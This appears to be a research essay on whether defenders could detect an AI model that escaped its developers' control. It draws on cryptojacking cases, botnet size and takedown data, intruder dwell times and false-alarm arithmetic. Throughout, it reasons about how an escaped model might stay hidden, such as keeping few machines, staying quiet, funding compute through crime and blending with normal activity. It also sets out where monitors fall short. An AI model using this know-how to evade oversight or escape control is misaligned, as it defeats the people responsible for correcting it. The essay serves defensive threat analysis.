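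This theft is the closest in the public record to an AI system that spreads by hijacking other people's computers. However, people had chosen the agent's goals, and it relied on borrowed models for its planning. It had to send its instructions as text to servers whose owners could read them, and Symantec owned one of those servers. An escaped model with its own weights would plan on machines it already controlled, so defenders running a decoy would see its attempts to get in, but not its reasons or next steps.

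Poireault writes that Symantec's researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques. They were more concerned that a single agent had combined them, because this lets less skilled criminals run a broad campaign. If the techniques are familiar, defences against ordinary break-ins and miners should stop many of the attacks, even if they become much more numerous.

### Would the same signals reveal an escaped model?

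An escaped model on hijacked machines would share some of a miner's traces, lack others and add one or two of its own:

| Signal | Cryptojacker | Escaped model on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected bill | Yes, if the victim pays by use | Yes, if the victim pays by use |
| Sustained processor load | Almost constant | Heavy while the model is working |
| New machines in an account | Often | Only if it expands that way |
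| Contact with mining services | Almost always | No |
| Program with a known signature | Often XMRig | Perhaps not; many legitimate customers run similar software |
| Arrival of a very large file | No | About 1,000 GB for a trillion-parameter model at one byte each |

The signs of illicit cryptocurrency mining that could also point to an escaped model are the vague ones, such as odd bills and busy machines. A bill can jump because a project went well or because somebody forgot to switch off a test. If a hospital's computers contact a known mining pool, there is hardly any innocent explanation, so defenders can act at once. They have no similar list of places that escaped models contact, so they would have to look into each odd bill and busy machine, and most would turn out to be harmless.

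Processor load is also least informative on the machines an escaped model would need most. Constant heavy use stands out on an office computer or a small web server, but these machines usually lack the memory to run a large model at a useful speed. A company buys data-centre GPUs to keep them busy, often running AI models, and may worry more when they sit idle. However, GPUs are expensive and staff often have to wait their turn for them, so if thirteen were always unavailable, somebody might complain before any software raised an alarm.

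The large file is a more promising signal. A mining program is tiny, but a trillion-parameter model can't run on stolen machines until its weights are copied there. A 1,000 GB transfer should stand out at a company that never works with AI. It would stand out less at an AI company, which regularly downloads files of that size and is also more likely to have the chips the model needs.

Signs that an AI was responsible would not be enough to make an escaped model stand out either, because security teams must already sort through a good deal of AI activity. CrowdStrike says that AI agents now trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the rate that people do. THE Journal stresses that this figure measures how much there is to investigate, not how skilful the agents are.

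All of this applies only if the model steals computing from someone. If an escaped model paid for its machines, the record of stolen computing would be of little use, except to show that cloud providers sometimes notice activity their customers miss.

### What about the thefts nobody found?

Apart from the decoys' recordings, all these figures and cases come from thefts that somebody discovered. Suppose criminals carry out 100 large thefts and 100 small ones, and victims discover 90 of the large ones and 10 of the small ones. The published record would then contain nine large thefts for every small one, although both were equally common. A reader would conclude that thefts of computing power are usually large and conspicuous and end badly for the thief.

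Nobody knows what proportion of computing thefts go unnoticed. Sophos says that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can directly show, and the same must be true of quiet thefts of computing. USAID learned of its loss because Microsoft contacted it. The agency wasn't continuously watching its alerts, so a much smaller theft there might not have been recorded.

The bias also makes it hard to test the argument that growth exposes an escaped model. Most of the thefts described here were large, involving hundreds of containers, thousands of requests or six-figure bills. Large thefts may be easier to discover, as the argument predicts. But criminals may also not bother with small ones, because mining on a single ordinary computer earns very little. Either explanation would produce much the same reports. To tell which is right, researchers would need to know the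 size of the operations that lasted for years as well as those that victims cut short.

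## What do botnets show about size and survival?

Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, supply some of those sizes and lifespans. Criminals have been building them for more than twenty years. Police and researchers have published rough sizes for many of them, often with the dates when they started and were disrupted. If size exposes an operation, defenders should have found the big botnets sooner than the small ones.

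### How do researchers count hijacked devices?

The devices in a botnet belong to strangers all over the world, so nobody can count them directly. Researchers instead count the contacts the devices make with other computers.

Some researchers use decoys, like the ones that recorded thieves looking for AI servers. Others use a *network telescope*, a block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so any traffic that arrives there probably comes from an infected device or some other scanner. Both methods miss any device that never contacts them.

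A crawler searches more actively. In botnets whose infected devices exchange messages, it can pose as one of those devices and query each one it meets about others. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, ran crawlers for more than eight months on Hajime and Mozi, two descendants of the older Mirai botnet.

Defenders can often see much more by taking over a *control address*, the internet address that infected devices contact for orders. The devices then connect to the defenders, who can record each contact.

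Companies that carry internet traffic also have records, which are most useful for *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attacks. In these attacks, many devices flood a website with junk traffic until it can't answer real visitors. Arelion, which runs a global network, attributed about a third of the DDoS traffic it carried to a botnet called Aisuru (Tarre, 2026, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*). It estimated that Aisuru had more than 500,000 devices. But a network company sees only the traffic that crosses its own network, and a hijacked device that isn't attacking may look like any other device.

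### Why do the estimates differ?

Most of these methods count IP addresses, which are numbers that identify internet connections rather than individual devices. All the devices in a home usually share one address, which makes the count too low. The count can also be too high, because internet providers give many homes a new address from time to time and one device can then appear under several. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) relies on daily counts because earlier research had found that changing addresses distort the figures over periods longer than 24 hours.

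Over the eight months, Böck and colleagues recorded about 0.9 million addresses for each of the two botnets they studied, but only about 14,000 to 17,000 infected devices on a given day. Treating the long-run total as the size of the botnet would overstate it by a factor of more than fifty.

Journalists sometimes mistake the number of addresses linked to a botnet for the number of infected machines. Police disrupted the Sality botnet in August 2026. Europol linked more than 11 million addresses to it, but said that its operator had access to at most about one million machines at its peak (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026). *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reported 11 million infected devices.

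The best-documented recent count is of Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes. *Kimwolf Exposed* describes how the Chinese security team QiAnXin XLab took over one of the botnet's control addresses in December 2025. The team received connections from about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. Many addresses appeared on more than one day, so the three-day total was 2.7 million different addresses.

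The team concluded that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices, because the team had captured only some of the control addresses and people in different time zones don't all have their televisions on at once. The team's daily count peaked on a day when somebody else had shut down other control addresses, which sent more devices to the ones it held. After the operators reorganised the network, the count fell by almost 90%, to about 200,000, mostly because the team could no longer see the devices.

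Other estimates of Kimwolf's size vary by a factor of two or more. US court papers say it infected over a million devices, according to The Record. Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* gives a figure of more than two million, based on work by researchers who saw about 12 million addresses a week. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, estimates one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf combined, according to VPN Central's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals*. These differences matter little when the botnets being compared range from about a dozen machines to millions.

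### Did defenders find the large ones sooner?

911 S5, one of the biggest and longest-lived botnets, charged criminals to route their traffic through hijacked home computers, which made it appear to come from innocent households. According to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, the service used millions of Windows computers, associated with 19 million IP addresses, between 2014 and July 2022. The director of the FBI called it "likely the world's largest botnet ever".

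NadMesh, which searches the internet for badly protected AI servers, is at the other extreme. QiAnXin XLab first saw it in early July 2026 and describes it in *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* as still at an early stage. XLab also published pictures of the operator's control panel. Callahan (2026) points out in *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* that one counter on the panel showed 16 active machines and another showed 12.

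The table's start dates for Aisuru and Kimwolf come from *Kimwolf v7 Hides DDoS Traffic Behind Chrome Fingerprints and Ethereum* (Paganini, 2026). US authorities acted against both botnets on 19 March 2026.

| Botnet | Estimated size | Main use | Time before a public report | Time before disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 (from 2014) | Millions of home computers over its life | Relaying customers' traffic | Unclear | About ten years |
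| Sality (from about 2003) | Up to a million machines at its peak | Crime for profit | Unclear, but police were working on it by 2017 | About 23 years |
| Aisuru (from mid-2024) | Over 500,000 devices | DDoS attacks | At most about 15 months | Under two years |
| Kimwolf (from August 2025 or earlier) | One to two million devices, or more | Relaying traffic and DDoS attacks | About four months | About seven months |
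| NadMesh (first seen July 2026) | 12 or 16 machines, by its own panel | Stealing keys to cloud and AI accounts | About two weeks after the first sighting | None reported |

Two of the largest networks lasted ten years or more, while researchers publicly described the smallest within about two weeks of noticing it. At first glance, this is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the growth argument.

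However, the comparison is biased against the growth argument, because botnets that survive longer have more time to grow. Long-lived botnets would tend to be large even if every extra machine made discovery more likely. NadMesh may also have been running for months before anyone saw it. Five well-known cases are also a poor sample, since people rarely write about a botnet of a dozen machines unless it does something unusual.

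The date a botnet was disrupted is an even weaker guide to how well it hid. Europol traces the police work against Sality back to 2017, so the botnet kept running for about nine years after that work began. The US operation in March also hit two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, court papers attribute over 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru and just over 1,000 to Mossad, yet both lost their servers on the same day. The timing depended on when investigators in several countries were ready.

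#### What the long-lived networks imply about owners

The growth argument's formula used p, the chance that any one owner notices something in a month. It can also be run backwards. Suppose a relay network contains a million home computers at a time, and each owner has a one-in-a-million chance per month of noticing something and triggering an investigation of the whole network. The chance of an investigation is then 63% in the first month, and the network has about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting a year without one.

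A network of that size that ran for several years must therefore have had a much lower p. This is quite plausible for home computers, because relaying a stranger's traffic takes little processing power, and an owner who notices something odd will probably clean or replace the computer without telling anyone. The growth argument's second premise, that each outsider may notice, could be true even if its third premise, that noticing leads to action against the whole operation, almost always fails.

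#### The case where size did expose a botnet

Kimwolf is the best evidence for the growth argument. When researchers received their first sample of it on 24 October 2025, one of its control addresses ranked second on Cloudflare's list of the most popular addresses on the internet. A week later, that address ranked first, ahead of Google.

Defenders had a strong clue to the botnet's size before its biggest burst of attacks in late November. The third premise also held up well here, because all the devices needed orders. Within about six weeks of receiving one sample, researchers could observe well over a million devices through a single captured address.

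But an escaped model would be very unlikely to show up in this way. Even a thousand copies would be a tiny operation compared with a botnet of a million television boxes, and they wouldn't appear in any public ranking. It's also unclear whether the copies would depend on a shared control address.

### Size and noise

The growth formula includes only the people who own or sell the machines, but the outsiders affected by a botnet also include the targets of whatever its machines do. A botnet's *noise*, the activity that outsiders notice, can be much greater or smaller than its number of machines would suggest.

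DDoS attacks are very noisy. The target and the companies that carry the traffic know within minutes that something is wrong. Some of the attacks by the four botnets disrupted in March reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. Some also hit the US Department of Defense's network, which is likely to draw more attention than slowing down a consumer's device, and the department's investigators carried out the seizures.

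Kimwolf mostly relayed traffic and launched few attacks until November 2025. QiAnXin XLab counted 1.7 billion attack commands between 19 and 22 November, aimed at addresses all over the world, and suspected that the operators were just showing off. But according to court papers, Kimwolf issued more than 25,000 attack commands in total. The two figures presumably count different things, perhaps orders in one case and targets in the other, so attack counts may be an unreliable way for outsiders to compare botnets.

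A relay network does not usually attack anyone itself. The owner of a computer in the network loses a little bandwidth and so has little to report, and the customer wants the service to continue. The victims of the customers' crimes notice the fraud, but a benefits office that receives a false claim has no particular reason to suspect a botnet. The United States estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, with confirmed losses of over $5.9 billion, came from addresses that 911 S5 had compromised.

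Investigators first focused on 911 S5 while investigating a much smaller crime. People in Ghana and the United States had used its connections to place about 2,525 orders with stolen credit cards at an online shop for the American military. The orders were worth $5.5 million, but fraud checks and investigators stopped most of them, and the actual loss was about $254,000.

Sality was also fairly quiet. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike, which helped disrupt the botnet, attributed only three DDoS attacks to it in 23 years. Its operator mostly wanted money and had little to gain from knocking websites offline.

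Governments run quiet botnets as well. *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) describes one tied to Chinese state-sponsored hackers that surveys other people's systems, especially US military ones. Researchers first noticed it in late 2023 as part of the larger KV-botnet.

These cases suggest that noise predicts discovery better than size does, though five or six cases can't prove it. Kimwolf fits this pattern poorly, because it was mostly a relay network and researchers still found it within a few months. Defenders also have better tools now than in 2014, so some of the difference between 911 S5 and Kimwolf may reflect when they operated.

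NadMesh fits the pattern well. It had very few machines, if the count in its panel is accurate, but QiAnXin XLab saw it sending copies of itself across the internet on a large scale. Even a small operation is easy to notice when it contacts thousands of machines, some of which belong to security researchers.

An escaped model's survival could therefore depend as much on the work it did as on the number of chips it used. If it ran scams, its victims might go to the police, who could investigate the scam without ever noticing a cloud bill. Customers who paid it for ordinary work would have nothing to complain about.

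### How often do botnets come back?

Disrupting a botnet usually means seizing its control addresses and servers, which leaves the infected devices in people's homes still to be cleaned. After the Sality operation, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation began working with internet providers to identify the infected machines. Until that work is finished, some of the devices may be open to other criminals.

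There is no reliable figure for the share of botnets that return after a takedown. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a survey of 19 takedowns from 2008 to 2014, but its author had not yet released the data. The paper's own study used download records from 12 million Symantec customers to follow three malware operations that police and security companies had targeted in late 2015. All three remained active in some form. The paper also cites an earlier study of spam, which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, although those that included seizing equipment tended to work better in the long run.

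The most careful measurement concerns websites that sell DDoS attacks, which are a business built on botnets and similar tools. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of seizures:

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
| Sites that returned | Over half | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% | Minimal |

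The overall effect on the number of attacks lasted about six weeks at most. But the sites that returned had 80–90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business. A count of returning sites would not show this damage. The figures may not carry over to botnets, because a website may struggle to win back its customers, whereas infected devices don't have to be persuaded.

Several botnets and related services have come back recently:

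- Kimwolf was running again in August 2026, five months after the seizure of its servers and three months after the arrest of an alleged operator. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that the new version had been active since February, before the seizure, and that it's unclear whether the same people run it.
- Moobot was still active in August 2026, more than two years after a US court authorised its disruption in early 2024, according to Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*.
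- JDY grew again after the US government's action against KV-botnet.
- Police struck StealC, a service that steals passwords, in June 2026 and again in November. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*, covers the first operation and Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, the second.

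This list can't show how often botnets return after being shut down, because those that never return don't make the news. The people behind 911 S5 tried to rebuild it under another name, and police seized the new service along with what remained of the old one. CrowdStrike calls the damage to Sality irrecoverable, but three months is too short to judge that for a network that lasted 23 years.

The November operation was the latest in a long campaign by European and North American police. It also hit Gootloader, which criminals used to prepare ransomware attacks and which had long eluded investigators. The Dutch police (Politie) reported in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that the partners had seized 218 web addresses and cleaned 681 infected websites. Such efforts seem to have some effect. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering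 their botnets with greater precision and control’* that DDoS attacks have become less frequent but more intense, partly because criminals now also use hijacked cloud servers.

Mirai shows that a botnet's code can outlast the original network. It made headlines in 2016, and after somebody published its code, other criminals built their own versions and fought over the same devices. Ten years later, its descendants include Aisuru and Kimwolf. Seizing a server doesn't remove code that thousands of people have already downloaded, and defenders would face the same problem if an escaped model's weights became public.

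### How much of this applies to an escaped model?

Most hijacked devices, such as cameras and television boxes, are far too weak to run a frontier model. A million television boxes have a lot of memory in total, but a model spread across their home connections would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

A botnet could more easily provide money. According to the indictment, 911 S5 brought in about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022, or roughly $22 million a year. At $1 an hour per GPU, that income would rent about 2,500 GPUs around the clock, enough for about 190 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

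NadMesh's operator is less interested in the hijacked machines than in the passwords and keys stored on them. According to the botnet's control panel, it has collected 3,811 different keys to Amazon's cloud service. If that is even partly true, a botnet of about a dozen machines could give its operator access to far more computing power than a million hijacked cameras would. The number of infected devices would then be a poor measure of how dangerous the operation was.

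An escaped model would probably have a worse chance of surviving than the long lives of some botnets suggest. People rarely check how hard a security camera is working, but data-centre GPUs are expensive and in demand, so their owners should be much more likely to notice an intrusion than the owners of home computers. But an escaped model could use thousands of times fewer machines than these botnets, so far fewer owners could notice it.

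Botnets also have human operators, whose personal behavior can get them into trouble. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) publicly named a suspect in the Kimwolf case after a campaign of attacks and harassment against the site's author and a security researcher. Canadian police arrested the man, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, three months later. The alleged administrator of 911 S5 had spent his earnings on a Ferrari, luxury watches and 21 properties, which left the authorities many assets to seize. An escaped model would have no person to arrest and would be unlikely to buy luxury goods.

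That removes one of the strongest tools the police have, but the absence of a human operator also helps defenders. A criminal who loses every server still has the plans and skill to rebuild from a laptop, whereas an escaped model exists only where its weights are stored. If defenders found every copy, nobody would be left to rebuild the operation, but any copy they missed could do so.

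## How well can defenders find quiet activity?

Even the quiet botnets mostly involved thousands of machines, so they are weak evidence about an escaped model that uses only thirteen chips. Spies who stay inside an organisation's network for months are a better comparison. Security companies measure such intruders' *dwell time*, the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery.

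*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports dwell times, meaning how long intruders were present before they were detected, for the cases that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for their government.

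If every spy faced the same chance of discovery each month, a median of 122 days would put that chance at about 16%, and one spy in eight would go undetected for more than a year. The real chances vary a lot. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes one set of cases in which intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the records of how these intruders got in were often gone by the time anyone noticed them. Defenders who found an escaped model that late might be unable to work out where it came from or where else it had copied itself.

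Half of the spies in Mandiant's cases went undetected for at least four months. An escaped model's edge over freely available models might last three to ten months, so a model that was as hard to find could well lose that edge before anyone noticed it.

### Acting fast or staying long

Kutscher contrasts criminals who aim for immediate impact with spies and dishonest insiders who aim to stay. This is the nearest human parallel to an escaped model's choice between growing and hiding. Some criminal gangs specialise in breaking in, then hand their access to a second gang that does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

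Criminals can move this fast because they don't need to keep access to the systems they break into. A ransomware gang has to reveal its attack to collect a ransom, and it can leave once it has the money. According to Mandiant, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. An escaped model that grew quickly would run similar risks, but if it lost its machines, it would have nothing left to run on unless it had copies elsewhere.

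An escaped model would need time, as a spy does. But 122 days may overestimate how long it could stay hidden on hijacked machines, because their owners could notice the heavy load.

The North Korean workers earn money by doing work that an employer asked for, with an account that the employer gave them, so there may be no break-in for security software to detect. An escaped model that took freelance jobs, as METR imagined in 2023, would be in much the same position. The workers' long dwell time suggests that a company can deal with an impostor every day for months without noticing, presumably because the work is good enough. However, a model might find it harder to get hired than these workers, who are people and can turn up to a job interview.

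### Which intruders are missing from the figures?

Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024, and an outsider told them in 34%. Excluding cases where the intruders announced themselves, outsiders made about 40% of the discoveries, so USAID was not unusual in learning of its cryptojacker from Microsoft.

Mandiant's figures, like the records of stolen computing, include only what somebody discovered, so they don't measure the share of all intruders that organisations find. Suppose Mandiant investigated 100 spying cases and nobody noticed another 100. Defenders would have found 50 intruders within 122 days, which is half of the known cases but only a quarter of all 200.

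The median can also change when defenders are no better or worse at finding intruders. Kutscher thinks the rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects more sophisticated intruders. Mandiant's longer report attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of those Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%. Adding long cases raises the median even if each kind of intruder is as easy to catch as before. Better detection could also raise it, by uncovering spies who had gone undetected for years.

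### How does detection software work?

*Signature detection* starts from a known threat. An analyst studies an attacker's program or a record of an attack, works out what distinguishes it from innocent activity, and writes a description, or signature, for detection software to look for. A broad signature catches more variations of the attack but also matches more innocent activity.

*Anomaly detection* starts from ordinary activity:

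1. The software collects records of what an account or computer usually does, such as when it is busy and how much data it sends.
2. It builds a statistical picture of normal behaviour from those records.
3. It scores new activity by how far it departs from the picture.
4. If the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen, the software raises an alarm.
5. A person, or nowadays perhaps an AI system, works out whether the activity is an attack or is merely unusual.

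Nobody can write a signature for escaped models in general, because nobody has a confirmed example. A developer could write one for its own model's weights, but only if it knew the model had escaped. Anomaly detection is attractive for this problem because it needs no earlier example, but its weakness is that most unusual activity is harmless.

Changing the threshold can't remove this weakness, because lowering it to catch more attacks also flags more innocent activity.

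### Why do rare events produce so many false alarms?

Suppose a cloud provider has one million customer accounts, and somebody is misusing ten of them. The provider's software catches 99% of misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It will catch about ten misused accounts but also flag about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be correct.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let b be the *base rate*, the share of accounts that somebody is misusing. Let d be the share of misused accounts that the software catches, and f the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. Then

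share of alarms that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. Catching 100% of the misused accounts instead of 99% would barely change the result, but reducing the false alarms changes it a great deal:

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10,000 | About 10 | 0.1% |
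| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | About 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | About 10 | 50% |

If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the alarms in the first row would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. Those in the last row would take ten hours.

Real defenders may face a harder problem than this. If the software checks every account every day, even the last row could produce ten new false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, with still only ten misused accounts to find. There may also be fewer than ten misused accounts. If an escaped model had one account among the million, the last row would give ten false alarms for one true one. If no model had escaped, every alarm would be false, and the defenders would have no way of knowing that.

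### The classic objections

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to a small office with a few dozen computers. Axelsson assumed that they produced 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. If software caught both and raised one false alarm per 100,000 events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson wrote that people would stop caring about the alarms at that rate.

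He worried as much about how security staff would respond to false alarms as about the arithmetic. Nobody had tested this, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false.

Axelsson concluded that software for such an office would need to raise fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 events. He compared published test results with this standard. In the only study he had of anomaly detectors, the false alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors came close to the standard, but in the largest test of such systems, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to them. Signature detectors therefore performed best on familiar attacks, which least resemble what an escaped model would do. Axelsson added that nobody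 had proved that the standard could not be met.

He expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more records. At one false alarm per 100,000 events, CrowdStrike's 7 trillion events a day would now produce 70 million false alarms.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors while working security teams used so few. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble earlier examples, as a spam filter does, but anomaly detection requires it to find things that resemble nothing it has seen. Mistakes are also unusually harmful. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage.

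Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that ordinary network traffic varies enormously, so something unusual is always happening. Even when software correctly reports that an event is unusual, the security team has to find out what it means. They thought machine learning could still be useful for security, and advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-understood kind of attack instead of at anything out of the ordinary.

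### What do recent tests find?

Security teams still get far more alerts than they can investigate, often tens of thousands a day according to *CORTEX* (2025). *CORTEX* cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, but also industry surveys that put the figure at 40–45%. The gap may be partly due to differing definitions. A rule often correctly spots a suspicious pattern that turns out to be innocent, and people may disagree about whether to call that a false alarm.

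Much recent research therefore tests whether AI models can sort the alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network through ordinary security software. They gave the resulting alerts one at a time to AI agents, which could search the surrounding records before dismissing each alert or passing it to a person. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

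Agents using five common ways of organising their reasoning missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The team then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. This works out to seven missed attack alerts and about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts.

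However, the attack was not quiet. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder probing a web server for files and weaknesses, and only two from the intruder gaining more control over a machine. The alerts were also easier to tell apart than the first five scores suggest. Two of the security software's rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so passing on every alert from those two rules would have beaten the new system. Nobody could have known this without seeing which alerts were attacks, and on another network the same rules might flag plenty of innocent activity. Still, the result supports the advice in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) to compare any new detector with a simple one, since a test may just be easy if a simple method scores 99.9% on it.

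The team also found that when the investigating agent's searches for related events returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty search may mean only that the agent looked in the wrong place. An intruder who does very little leaves very little to find, so an investigator that treats an empty search as reassuring will do worst on the quietest cases.

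*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested general-purpose models on two smaller sets of network alerts. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, tested a system built at Uber to watch the AI agents that its employees use. The tests look quite different when we compare how common the attacks were:

| Test | Items | Share that were attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
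| Tsegai and colleagues, new system | 1,247 alerts | 18% | 3% | About 1.2% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 alerts | 50% | None of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | 35 alerts | 14% | 1 of 5 | None of 30 |
| Li and colleagues, Uber's system | 302 agent tasks | 14% | 33% | None of 260 |

In every test, more than one item in eight was an attack, compared with one misused account in 100,000 in the example with a million accounts. A large share of attacks doesn't by itself change a detector's false alarm rate, but it makes a high rate look acceptable. Wrongly flagging four of 50 harmless alerts seems like a good result, but the same rate would flag about 80,000 harmless accounts in the example.

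These tests are also too small to measure the false alarm rates that matter. If Uber's system flagged 1% of harmless tasks, it would have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 260 in a test. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms daily. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need to run roughly 300,000 harmless tasks with no false alarms.

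Larger tests would still depend on correctly labelled attacks. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of software that traces how activity spreads between programs and files, warns that a score can be reproducible even if the labels are wrong. A threshold that suits one network may also not suit another. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that benchmark error rates will hold in real use.

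### "We never really succeeded at that"

An AI security engineer who had worked in detection told Bollinger and colleagues about years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour by servers and browsers automatically: "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats had worked better. This is one person's account, but it is first-hand, and it is what we would expect from Axelsson's arithmetic.

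An AI safety researcher in the same study thought anomaly detection was the best available way to find threats nobody had seen before, but he conceded a sufficiently advanced AI could make itself indistinguishable from normal activity. He and the engineer interviewed may not disagree much, since the engineer was describing what had worked against threats with known examples, while the researcher was asking what could work against a threat without any.

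Kutscher also recommends looking for unusual behaviour, because attackers now change their programs and addresses too quickly for lists of known ones to be enough. But he names specific behaviours to watch for, such as abnormally large automated requests for data, which is closer to Sommer and Paxson's advice than to the generic systems that disappointed the engineer.

It isn't clear which behaviour would identify an escaped model. Three of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees discussed this in detail, and all three doubted that the timing of a model's actions would be a reliable sign. They had more confidence in signs from what it produces, such as a mismatch between skill and purpose. For example, it might attack an unimportant target with the skill of a government's hackers. These were expert guesses, since none of the three had seen an escaped model.

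### Combining weak signals

A signal too weak to justify an alarm by itself may be useful when combined with others. Suppose three signals each appear in 99% of misused accounts and 1% of honest ones. If the signals are independent, only one honest account in a million will show all three. The provider in the example would get about one false alarm and still catch nearly all of the ten misused accounts.

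Combining signals helps most when no ordinary event causes all of them, but real signals are rarely independent. When an honest start-up launches an AI product, its bill jumps, its machines get busy and it downloads a very large file, all in the same week. The combination might appear in one honest account in a thousand instead of one in a million, which would put the provider back in the second row of the table.

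The best public evidence for this approach is that Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents in July 2026 by connecting several signals. The agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days for human intruders. But investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and a model that took only a few dozen in the same time would have given the software far fewer signals to connect. Hugging Face also hasn't published how many false alarms its system raises or how many intrusions it has missed, so we can't judge from one success how reliable the method is.

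### Searching fewer accounts

Defenders can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller group. Suppose only 10,000 of the million accounts rent enough chips to run a large model, and all ten misused accounts are among them. Software that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will raise about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. About 9% of alarms will be true, the same share as if the provider had searched all million accounts with a false alarm rate a hundred times lower. But the search will miss any misused account outside the smaller group.

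Uber's system works on a narrow group in this sense, because it examines only the sessions of AI agents on the company's own computers. It had been running for more than ten months on over 7,200 machines when Li and colleagues described it. For each session, it records what the user asked for, how the agent reasoned and which tools it used. A language model quickly checks for anything suspicious, and a slower check then looks at the tools' code and the company's rules. The team accepted more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms, because each false alarm starts an expensive response.

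Its most precise component, a filter that stops passwords and access keys from leaking, was right in 206 of 212 cases (97.2%) drawn from hundreds of thousands of sessions. This is good evidence that defenders can find something rare without many false alarms when they know what it looks like. Access keys often have a recognisable format, but there is no known equivalent for an escaped model's account. Uber can also read the prompts and reasoning of its own employees' agents, whereas a cloud provider normally can't read those of its customers.

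The base rate also rises if defenders look for any suspicious activity, not only for escaped models. A software engineer recommended this approach to Bollinger and colleagues, saying that telling AI agents from people would be "futile". If ordinary criminals were misusing another 1,000 of the million accounts, and software wrongly flagged one honest account in 1,000, about half of the alarms would be correct. Most of the correct alarms would lead to ordinary criminals rather than an escaped model, but the provider would have a reason to keep investigating alarms.

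### Letting AI investigate the alarms

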